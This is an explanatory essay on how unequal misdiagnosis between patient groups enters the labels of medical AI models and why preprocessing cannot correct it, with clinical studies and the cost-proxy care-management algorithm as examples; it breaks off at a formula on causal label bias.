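# Limits of preprocessing against bias from unequal misdiagnosis in medical AI

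## Where can bias in a diagnostic model come from?

A diagnostic model estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular disease from information such as age, symptoms, blood tests or a scan. Developers build most of these models, from simple regression formulas to neural networks, by fitting them to the diagnoses in earlier patients' records. If doctors overlooked a disease more often in women than in men, a model fitted to their records can also miss it more often in women. Developers have many techniques for reducing such differences between groups of patients. One of these, preprocessing, changes the training data before fitting and works well against some sources of bias. Unequal misdiagnosis is harder to correct this way because the errors are in the diagnoses to which developers fit the model.

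### Features, true condition and label

ADNEX is a diagnostic model that estimates before an operation whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a running example. The model's developers used data on 5,909 patients. In training data of this kind, each patient is one row of a table. Most of the row holds the patient's features, the information the model may use as input. One further entry holds the label, the answer the model should learn to predict, here "malignant" or "benign".

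A typical fitting algorithm starts from arbitrary settings, computes a probability for every row, and uses a formula called a loss function to measure how far those probabilities are from the labels. It then adjusts the settings slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process until the loss stops falling, without ever checking whether the labels are correct.

This matters little for ovarian tumours, since the women were due for surgery and a pathologist can examine the removed tissue. Many diagnoses rest on much weaker evidence. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, point out that developers treat labels as "ground truth" even though a recorded diagnosis is often one clinician's subjective decision.

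The label and the disease are different things. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this difference for medical images. A patient has an underlying condition, Z, which causes visible signs in the scan, X. Nobody can observe Z directly, so developers train the model on a proxy, the label Y, collected with the scans. Where Y and Z disagree, the model learns to predict Y.

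Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and comes to an emergency department with nausea, sweating and an ache in her jaw. She is having a heart attack, but because she has no chest pain, the doctor suspects indigestion and sends her home without a cardiac test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that physicians test some patients for heart attack needlessly, fail to test others who need it, and seem to give too much weight to salient signs such as chest pain. Women can also have different symptoms from men in acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attack. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, warn that the resulting delays in care may skew labels that developers draw from clinical notes.

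Ruth survives, and a year later the hospital assembles data for a heart attack model. The developers search the records for a heart attack code, find none under Ruth's name, and enter her as a healthy patient. Her features (58, female, nausea, jaw pain) are correct, but her label is "no heart attack" even though she had one. During training, a high probability on Ruth's row counts as an error, so the fitting algorithm adjusts the model's settings to lower it. One such row among thousands has almost no effect. But if doctors sent home many women with Ruth's symptoms, all those rows push the settings in the same direction, and the finished model will give a low probability of heart attack to future patients like her.

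Errors in medical records are typically asymmetric. As Chen and colleagues note, a recorded disease may be fairly reliable, but a missing entry can mean either that the patient was healthy or that somebody missed the disease. Missing entries can cause harm in a model's inputs as well as in its labels. Cross and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that allocates emergency beds partly by whether a patient's file contains a code for past heart failure. It cannot distinguish a patient who never had heart failure from one whose heart failure is recorded at another hospital, so it assigns both the lower risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, call it a characteristic of health data that "neither y nor x is measured perfectly", where y is the label and x the inputs.

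*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors in diagnostic labels from systematic ones. If labels are wrong completely at random within each group, a model may need more data, but it can still learn the right boundary between ill and healthy patients. Systematic error, such as underdiagnosis (recording no disease in a patient who has it), shifts that boundary unless developers account for it. From here on, "label bias" means labels that are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another.

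A better algorithm alone does not help either. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, observe that even a "perfect" model, one with no error on its training data, would fully reproduce the bias in that data.

### Counting a model's mistakes

Judging whether a model works worse for one group requires a measure of how well it works. Most common measures are calculated from a table of four counts. Van Calster and colleagues report these counts for ADNEX in 894 women whose data were not used to develop it. The model classifies a woman as high-risk if her estimated probability of malignancy is 10% or more.

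| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The base rate, the share of patients who have the disease, is 49% (434 of 894). The true-positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, here 95% (414 of 434). The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, here 36% (164 of 460). This rate is high because the threshold was deliberately set at 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needs. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cancers.

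Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 20% have the disease, and likewise for every other probability. A model can rank patients well and still give probabilities that are too low overall, as ADNEX did. Its probabilities implied roughly 353 malignant tumours among the 894 women, but there were 434, or 23% more.

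Checking a model for fairness usually means making such a table for each group and comparing the rates. One common requirement, called equal opportunity, is that the true-positive rate be the same in every group.

All these definitions have the true condition in the column headings. For most medical data, only the label is available, and using it instead changes the count. If a model correctly flags Ruth, the evaluators will count her as a false positive because her label is negative.

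### Three ways in which groups can differ

A diagnostic model may perform worse for one group because of who is in the data, how common the disease is, or how doctors labelled it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, called these causes population shift, prevalence shift and annotation shift. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, applied these terms to differences between groups of patients, in a dispute over whether chest X-ray models underdiagnose underserved patients.

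Population shift means the groups differ in size or make-up. A data set may contain mostly white patients, or its women may be older than its men. A smaller group has less influence on the fitted model because the loss is a sum over all rows.

Prevalence shift means that the base rate of a disease differs between groups. Sometimes the difference is medical. Alzheimer's disease, for example, is more common in older people, and Jones and colleagues argue that a model should use that information. In other cases the difference comes from how patients got into the data. If one racial group has poorer access to dermatologists, the patients from that group who reach a clinic may not be typical, and the share of them with skin cancer can differ from the share in the whole group.

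With annotation shift, similar patients in different groups get different labels. Ruth's case becomes annotation shift when it is part of a pattern in which doctors record a smaller share of women's heart attacks than of men's. Software can also cause annotation shift. Jones and colleagues imagine a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports more accurately in English than in Spanish, so patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals get worse labels for the same X-rays.

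The three causes call for different remedies. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that under population and prevalence shift, the relation between image and label stays the same across groups. Developers can then repair the disparity by resampling, giving some patients more weight in training or adjusting thresholds, provided they know what the ideal population should look like. Under annotation shift, the relation differs between groups. For example, the same shadow on a lung is labeled as disease in one group and as "no finding" in another. Bernhardt and colleagues say that this "cannot be corrected for" and that the most effective remedy, perhaps the only one, is to label the data again. A year later, Jones and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, allowed for a correction under strong assumptions about how the labels went wrong, though they doubted that developers can often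 justify such assumptions.

Looking at the data is not enough to tell the three apart. Most developers first count the patients in each group, which reveals part of population shift by showing who is scarce, but doesn't reveal prevalence shift or label bias. Counting recorded diagnoses per group can't separate those two, because the counts depend both on how many people were ill and on the detection rate, which is the share of ill patients whose disease is recorded. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 80 recorded cases among the men and 60 among the women. These counts would result if 100 men and 75 women were ill and doctors found 80% of the cases in both groups, which is prevalence shift with no label bias. The same counts would result if 100 people in each group were ill and doctors found 80% of the cases in men but only 60% in women, in which case the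 whole difference comes from the detection rate.

Richer data does not remove the ambiguity. Petersen and colleagues call label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", because a difference between groups may always reflect either biased labels or a real difference in health. Telling the two apart requires outside knowledge, such as a careful study of how doctors diagnose, or a second health outcome that does not depend on the same judgment.

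A model can perform worse on one group even when the groups are equally represented and the labels are good. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays by Larrazabal and colleagues in which models trained only on women did worse on women than on men for some conditions, including collapsed lung. One possible reason is that breast tissue obscures part of the image. A disease can also look different in different groups, or doctors may scan one group at a later stage of illness. Jones and colleagues treat this as a separate mechanism, presentation disparity. Like annotation shift, it can't be detected by counting patients, but it can occur even when the labels are correct.

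### Before, during and after training

Developers can try to reduce a disparity at three points. Preprocessing changes the data before training. It can duplicate, drop or reweight patient records, or change their features or labels. In-processing changes the training itself, for example by adding a penalty to the loss function when predictions differ too much between groups. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's output without changing the model, for example by using a separate threshold for each group.

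*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 papers, 267 of which tried to reduce bias. Of these, 176 intervened during training, 96 before it and 31 after it, with some papers doing more than one. Among the 96 that used preprocessing, 82 rebalanced the data. Rebalancing is a sensible response to population or prevalence shift. But it changes how much each row counts without correcting any labels, so the label in Ruth's row stays wrong.

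Changing the label is rarer and does not fit neatly into the scheme. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, only three of which changed the outcome being predicted. They put this change in a separate category, algorithm design, which comes before any data processing. Most of the 35 studies reported that their method reduced bias, but none tested it in a real clinical setting. The reviewers judged success by fairness metrics, which are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them.

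There is good evidence that careful work at these stages can remove some disparities. In *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023) removed significant accuracy gaps in models that diagnose brain disease from scans. But they add that preprocessing and model selection cannot remove bias in some situations. Their example is "different rates of misdiagnosis", where the recorded diagnosis is wrong more often for one group than for another.

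## How do unequal diagnostic errors arise and reach the training labels?

A sick patient gets a positive label only if several steps go right. She has to seek care and describe her symptoms, and a clinician has to order a test and read it correctly. Someone then has to make the right diagnosis and enter its code, and the developers' search has to find that code. Ruth's case went wrong when the doctor didn't order a test.

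A group's detection rate is the product of the shares of its ill patients who get through each step, so modest differences between groups compound. If each of four steps keeps 95% of the ill men who reach it and 90% of the ill women, the records will contain 81% of the men's cases and 66% of the women's.

The best clinical studies of unequal diagnostic errors each used a different method to establish the true condition without relying on the recorded diagnosis, and each method has its own limitations.

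### Seeking care and describing symptoms

Cross and colleagues note that whether people seek care at all varies between social groups. The effect on a data set depends on how developers assemble it. Someone who never sees a doctor is absent from a hospital's records. But if the data set covers everyone enrolled with an insurer, the same person appears without diagnoses and looks healthy.

Patients who do seek care may come late or with symptoms that don't suggest the right disease. *Sex differences in in-hospital mortality following a first acute myocardial infarction* covers 4,859 patients with a first heart attack at three emergency departments. The women had waited longer than the men before seeking help, more often had atypical symptoms, and more often received a less urgent triage score from the nurse. They then waited an average of 63 minutes for a physician, compared with 43 for the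 men. Everyone in this sample eventually got the right diagnosis, so the study can't show how many heart attacks doctors missed. *Association Between Sex and Prehospital Delay in Patients With Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Odoeke, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) also describes earlier findings on sex differences in prehospital delay as inconsistent.

Some heart attacks never bring the patient to a doctor, so to find them researchers have to examine people who have no complaint. *Sex and ethnic differences in unrecognized myocardial infarctions* (Hummel, van Oortmerssen and colleagues, 2024) used data from a study of 21,614 Amsterdam residents, recruited at random from the city's register within each of several ethnic groups. Participants had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether or not they had symptoms. The researchers counted a heart attack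 as unrecognized if the ECG showed a characteristic trace of old damage and the participant reported no past heart attack.

By this measure, 21.0% of the women's heart attacks (37 of 176) and 18.4% of the men's (58 of 315) had gone unrecognized, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier studies had mostly found a larger unrecognized share in women. The pattern also varied by ethnicity. The share was 25.0% in women and 6.5% in men among South-Asian Surinamese participants, but 18.2% in women and 40.0% in men among Moroccan participants. The percentages for ethnic groups are based on very few cases (four women and ten men in the Moroccan group), and an ECG reveals only heart attacks that leave a lasting trace. Still, the study suggests that a detection gap found in one population may not hold in another.

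### Getting a test

Doctors may undertest a group, meaning they test it less often than another group at the same level of risk. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured this in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (2024). They compared laboratory testing of Black and white adults in 541,310 emergency visits at the university's hospital and 336,824 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The Boston records belong to MIMIC-IV, a public data set that developers often use to train medical models.

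The white patients were about nine years older at the median, and older people get more tests, so a raw comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore paired each Black patient's visit with a white patient's visit to the same hospital, matching exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. They dropped visits without a match, which left 47,160 pairs in Boston and 70,755 in Michigan.

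They then compared seven common tests. Before matching, 69.6% of white and 60.5% of Black patients in Boston had a complete blood count, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. Matching reduced it to 1.7 points. Four tests showed a significant difference at both hospitals after matching:

| Test | White minus Black, Boston (points) | White minus Black, Michigan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 | 2.0 |
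| Metabolic panel | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture (for infection in the blood) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin (for heart damage) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The remaining three tests (arterial blood gas, BNP and d-dimer) showed no consistent difference across the two hospitals.

These gaps are small, and Black patients got more troponin tests than White patients, not fewer. Matching on triage score could hide part of a gap if nurses give Black patients lower priority for the same illness. *Racial Disparities in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain* reports that several studies found this. But Chang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis without the triage score. A more serious limit is that nobody knows how many tests were appropriate, so White patients may have had too many blood counts, or Black patients too few.

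### Reading the result

The same test can be less accurate for one group than for another. Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle, and laboratories call a result abnormal when it is above the level of 99% of healthy people. That threshold is lower for women than for men, so a single cut-off for everyone will miss heart damage more often in women.

*Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports a trial of 48,282 patients at ten hospitals. The hospitals switched at different times to a more sensitive test with cut-offs of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. The change raised the number of women classified as having heart muscle injury by 42% and the number of men by 6%.

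Studies disagree about how much more often heart attacks are missed in women than in men. In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015), two cardiologists independently judged the diagnosis in 1,126 patients. The share diagnosed with a heart attack rose from 11% to 22% in women and from 19% to 21% in men, according to the review *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*. The same review cites a Swedish study of 12,489 patients in which separate cut-offs for women and men raised diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, which is almost no sex difference.

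Because the cut-off partly defines the disease, it is hard to tell whether the additional women in the ten-hospital trial had an illness that doctors had been missing, and their outcomes don't settle the question. Among women with heart muscle injury, the share who had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year was 18% before the change and 17% after it. But these women remained much less likely than men to receive treatment, so better detection had little chance to help them.

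### Choosing a diagnosis

Even with test results, a clinician has to think of the right disease. *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms* describes a survey in which surgeons assessed a case of postoperative heart attack in either a male or a female patient. Heart attack was the first diagnosis for 45.1% of surgeons given the male patient and 21.7% of those given the female patient. After the survey provided more symptoms, 85.7% and 80.4%, respectively, had reached that diagnosis. The gap may be narrower in practice. *Challenges and Burdens in the Coronary Artery Disease Care Pathway*, a review, cites a misdiagnosis rate for acute coronary syndrome of 5% in women and 3% in men.

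*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) examined 187,188 adults admitted to hospitals in nine US states with a stroke in 2009. In 12.7% of the admissions, doctors had sent the patient home from an emergency visit with some other diagnosis in the previous 30 days. Some of these visits surely had nothing to do with the stroke, so the researchers counted a miss as probable only if the earlier diagnosis was a headache or dizziness, both common symptoms of stroke. There were 2,243 such patients, or 1.2% of those admitted.

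The timing of the visits supports their interpretation. The headache and dizziness visits clustered in the last few days before the admission, as one would expect if a small stroke preceded a large one. Visits for back or abdominal pain, the comparison group, were spread evenly over the month.

The researchers compared groups using odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios when events are rare. After adjustment for other patient and hospital characteristics, men's odds of a probable missed stroke were 0.75 times women's. Compared with white patients, the odds were 1.18 times as high for Black patients, 1.29 times for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 1.30 times for Hispanic patients. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar racial pattern for heart attack. Age made a much larger difference than race or sex. Doctors probably missed 4.0% of strokes in patients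 under 45 and 0.6% in those 75 or over.

If about 1% of strokes are missed, an odds ratio of 1.3 means a few additional misses per thousand strokes. The true figure may be higher, because the method counts a miss only if the patient came back. It omits patients who died at home or never returned, and if this happens more often in one group, the study will understate that group's disadvantage.

### Overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in Black patients

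Most of the errors described so far are missed diagnoses, but clinicians can also record the wrong disease, an error that researchers have long studied in psychiatry. In the United States, Black patients are more likely than white patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. One suspected reason is that clinicians overlook mood disorders such as bipolar disorder, which can also cause hallucinations and delusions. Diagnosing schizophrenia in a patient who actually has bipolar disorder produces two wrong labels, a false positive for schizophrenia and a false negative for bipolar disorder.

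No blood test can settle which diagnosis is right, so Strakowski, Keck and colleagues (2003), in *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders*, hid the patient's race from the experts who set the reference diagnosis. They recruited 195 Black and white patients with psychotic symptoms at a Cincinnati hospital. Trained staff recorded an interview with each patient, using a standard questionnaire. Two editors then removed every reference to ethnicity from the transcript and medical records and rewrote them in neutral language. Two psychiatrists read the edited versions and agreed on a diagnosis. The psychiatrists did no better than chance when asked to guess each patient's race.

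They concluded that 79 of the patients had a mood disorder. Of these 79, the hospital's own doctors had diagnosed a schizophrenia spectrum disorder in 4 of the 17 Black men (24%), but in only 1 of the 22 Black women, 1 of the 25 white men and 1 of the 15 white women. The numbers are very small, though the difference was statistically significant.

Interviewers who used the questionnaire and could see the patient still gave 29% of these Black men a schizophrenia spectrum diagnosis. Their disagreement with the blinded experts seemed to come from one item, whether the patient had psychotic symptoms at times without significant mood symptoms. The interviewers answered yes for 47% of the Black men, and the experts did so for 15%. Strakowski and colleagues found this only in a follow-up analysis and call it preliminary.

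Gara, Vega and colleagues' larger study, *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment* (2012), supports the main result, using a similar design with 610 patients at six US sites. Editors deleted names, places and turns of phrase that might reveal ethnicity (Healio, *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race*, 2012). With the blinded experts' judgement on mood disorder held constant, the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.7 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. But the Black patients had more severe psychosis, so clinicians may have been responding partly to a real difference in symptoms.

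Data from routine care point the same way, but more weakly. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) used records from outpatient clinics in New Jersey that had to screen every new patient for depression. Among patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis, 8 of 43 Black patients and 2 of 80 white patients screened positive for moderately severe or severe depression. A positive screen does not prove that a mood disorder was missed, because only about half to two-thirds of people with such scores meet the criteria for major depression.

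### Diseases that doctors find late

For slow diseases, the usual diagnostic error is a delay. Suppose a model is meant to predict who will develop kidney disease within five years. Two patients develop it in year three, but doctors diagnose one in year four and the other in year seven. The first gets a positive label and the second a negative one, even though both developed the disease within five years.

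*Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Timely Dementia Diagnosis* measured such delay by linking a long-running US survey of older people to claims from Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65. The survey classified 3,429 participants as having dementia. A diagnosis counted as timely if it appeared in the claims between three years before and one year after the interview that first showed dementia. Compared with white participants, the odds of a timely diagnosis were 0.71 times as high for Black participants and 0.61 times as high for Hispanic participants. Education explained almost half of the gap between Black and white participants, which could mean that doctors are slower to recognize dementia in people with less schooling. But the survey only estimates who has dementia, and if it overstates dementia in people with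 little schooling, part of the gap is an artefact.

Another approach is to compare how advanced a disease is when doctors first record it. The review *Examine Race/Ethnicity Disparities in Perception, Intention, and Screening of Dementia* summarizes a study of 10,472 Californian Medicare patients newly diagnosed with either dementia or mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia. Doctors diagnosed 23.3% of white, 18.3% of Black, 15.8% of Hispanic and 12.3% of Asian patients at the stage of mild cognitive impairment. In a study of brain scans for amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, the odds of already having dementia at enrollment were about twice as high for Black and Latinx participants as for other participants (*Differences in amyloid PET positivity based on ethnoracial group*). Inferring a late diagnosis from an advanced stage assumes that the disease progresses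 equally fast in every group.

In chronic disease, doctors sometimes overlook the groups they consider to be at low risk. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension are undiagnosed. In its own case study of chronic kidney disease, which used British health records, the odds of having a urine test for kidney damage in a given six months were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for people without it. Testing people with diabetes more often makes medical sense because diabetes damages the kidneys. But it also means that doctors will find early kidney disease sooner in them, and a model fitted to the recorded diagnoses will underestimate everyone else's risk.

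### From the chart to the label

Hospitals record a diagnosis as a code, usually from a standard list used for billing and statistics. *Application of the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction in Clinical Practice* compared heart attack codes in Scotland and Sweden with the verdicts of experts who had reviewed the cases. Agreement was excellent for type 1 heart attacks, which start with a clot in a coronary artery, but not for type 2, in which the heart runs short of oxygen for some other reason. In Scotland, 93% of patients with the kind of heart attack that is most obvious on an ECG had a recorded diagnosis, and the rate did not differ by sex or age. Records can therefore be nearly complete for everyone when the disease is unmistakable, but a group with more of the ambiguous cases will have worse labels even if coders treat all patients alike.

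Developers need a rule for turning records into labels, and for many conditions, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), the rule depends on a laboratory result. Chang and colleagues explain that when a patient never had the test, developers often assume the result would have been normal and label the patient as negative.

Assuming that untested patients are negative is convenient. In the matched Boston visits, only about one patient in ten had a blood culture, so dropping the rest would discard most of the data. The remaining patients would also be unusual, so a model trained on them might not work for untested patients. For most untested patients the negative label is correct, because doctors tend to test those who look ill.

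The rule mislabels patients who are ill but untested. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients have a blood infection, doctors take cultures from 800 of the white patients and 740 of the Black patients, and the test is always right. The rule then produces 200 false negative labels among the white patients and 260 among the Black patients. With a perfect test, a group's detection rate equals the share of its ill members whom doctors test.

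Chang and colleagues could not measure that share, because nobody knows which untested patients were ill. They instead compared testing rates among all patients with the same complaint and triage score. In Boston, white patients received about 90 more blood cultures per 10,000 visits than Black patients. If all 90 missing cultures would have been negative, the gap adds no label errors, but if nine would have been positive, it adds nine false negatives per 10,000 visits among Black patients. Equal testing rates would not guarantee equally accurate labels either, since doctors could still choose the wrong patients to test more often in one group. Real records therefore can't show how much the testing gap harms a model, so researchers have used simulations to estimate it.

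### More disease or more detection?

With overdiagnosis in the picture, the share of a group with a recorded diagnosis depends on three quantities. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of healthy people who wrongly receive the diagnosis, then

recorded share = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The records supply only the left-hand side. For a rare disease, even a very small *f* matters. If 1% of people in two groups have a disease and doctors find every case, wrongly diagnosing 2% of the healthy people in one group will triple that group's recorded rate, from 1% to about 3%.

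Sometimes an independent measurement shows that a recorded gap between groups is largely real. In the Amsterdam study, 3.5% of men and 1.4% of women had had a heart attack, counting unrecognized ones. The share of heart attacks that went unrecognized was similar in both sexes, so missed diagnoses explain little of the recorded gap.

Psychosis is much harder to judge. *Disparities in Psychotic Disorder Diagnoses and Other Negative Health Outcomes*, from the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes a study of almost 6 million patient records from Northern California by researchers at NIMH and the health care company Kaiser Permanente. Black patients had the highest rates of recorded psychotic disorders in every year from 2009 to 2019. But the researchers wrote that the study "cannot address whether disparities in diagnosis reflect true differences" in risk (quoted in Psychiatric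 News, 2023).

*Neighborhood social vulnerability and racial disparities in schizophrenia spectrum disorder prevalence* (Anglin, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) used clinician interviews instead of medical records. The sample was 4,764 adults from US households nationwide, whether or not they had ever sought treatment. Clinicians found schizophrenia spectrum disorders in 4.1% of Black and 1.2% of white participants. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds were 3.5 times as high for Black participants, with a wide margin of error (1.4 to 8.9). Adjusting for neighbourhood disadvantage lowered the ratio to 2.5, which was no longer statistically significant. Anglin and colleagues link the higher prevalence to social conditions rooted in structural racism, which would make it a real difference in illness.

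Strakowski disagrees about the main cause, and told the New York Amsterdam News (2025) that the gap is "mostly misdiagnosis based on race bias". The household survey can't refute this because, although it removes differences in access to care, it used the kind of structured interview that failed to remove the racial gap in Cincinnati. A meta-analysis summarized in *The weaponization of medicine* also found that structured interviews did not significantly reduce the disparity.

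Both explanations may be partly true. Black Americans could have a higher rate of schizophrenia and also receive the diagnosis wrongly more often. In that case, forcing the recorded rates to be equal would erase some real cases of illness from the data, while using the records unchanged would train the model to repeat the misdiagnoses.

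## Which medical algorithms have learned bias from their labels?

Researchers can seldom show that a model learned bias from its labels, because they rarely have an independent measure of illness. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal et al., 2022) reviewed the literature up to September 2021 and found only 12 studies that had tested a clinical model for racial bias. One of these found that chest X-ray models had unequal true-positive rates across groups, but it calculated those rates from the data set's own labels, not an independent measure of illness. Only one of the 12 studies concerned a model in routine clinical use, an algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. This algorithm is also the best-documented case of bias from a label, although the label was not a diagnosis.

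### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, predictions and later outcomes for one widely used commercial product. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess roughly 200 million people a year.

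The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that developers use in place of what they care about, in this case the need for care. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

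Cost was a reasonable choice in some ways, because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already have the figures, and the program exists partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This count relies on recorded diagnoses, so it would understate the gap if doctors had missed more illness in Black patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

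The algorithm looked fair when measured against cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost gives a Black patient the same score as a healthier white patient. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower overall cost, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

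Counting the selected patients by race would not have exposed the problem either. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold but about 12% of the sample, so the algorithm might have seemed to favour them.

To estimate what the share would be without the bias, the researchers ran a simulation in which they swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used the number of conditions patients actually had in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the often-quoted 46.5% does not describe a working algorithm.

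A second experiment gives a better idea of what changing the label can achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% by risk, in data held back from training.

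| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own target best, but all three predicted the other targets reasonably well. The racial make-up of the group varied much more than accuracy did, with almost twice as many Black patients when the model was trained on the health label as when it was trained on the cost label. A developer who compared only predictive accuracy could easily have thought the choice of label didn't matter.

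Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, but they had little effect on the share of enrolled patients who were Black. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

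The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, the Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The researchers and the company then changed the label from cost to an index that combined health and cost, and kept the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

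### What has changed since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues said that releasing the improved version more widely was a goal for a future round of development. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that their paper named neither the algorithm nor its developer, and that eight large insurers declined to comment on the findings.

On a June 2026 podcast from the health policy organization KFF, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the study. Another KFF publication, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), describes how a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from tools that use a patient's race. Removing race changes a tool's inputs but not its label. It would not have changed the care-management algorithm, which never used race.

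Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, while the US government narrows its requirements. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has called for equity audits of medical AI and for model cards, which are short documents describing a model, according to DHInsights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026). Such audits will only help if they test a model against the right outcome, since the 2019 algorithm would have passed an audit of its calibration for cost.

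### How a proxy label differs from a misdiagnosis

The algorithm's label in the care-management study was a sum of money, and the bias would have arisen even if every patient's diagnosis had been correct. Although the study is therefore not about misdiagnosis, Wang and colleagues cite it to support their warning about "different rates of misdiagnosis", and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites it in a sentence about underdiagnosis.

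The two problems do have the same statistical form. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, consider a label that is a consequence of the true condition. They treat it as unbiased if, among people in the same condition, it doesn't depend on their group. With *Z* for the true condition, *Y* for the label and *A* for the group, this means

P(*Y* | *Z*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *Z*)

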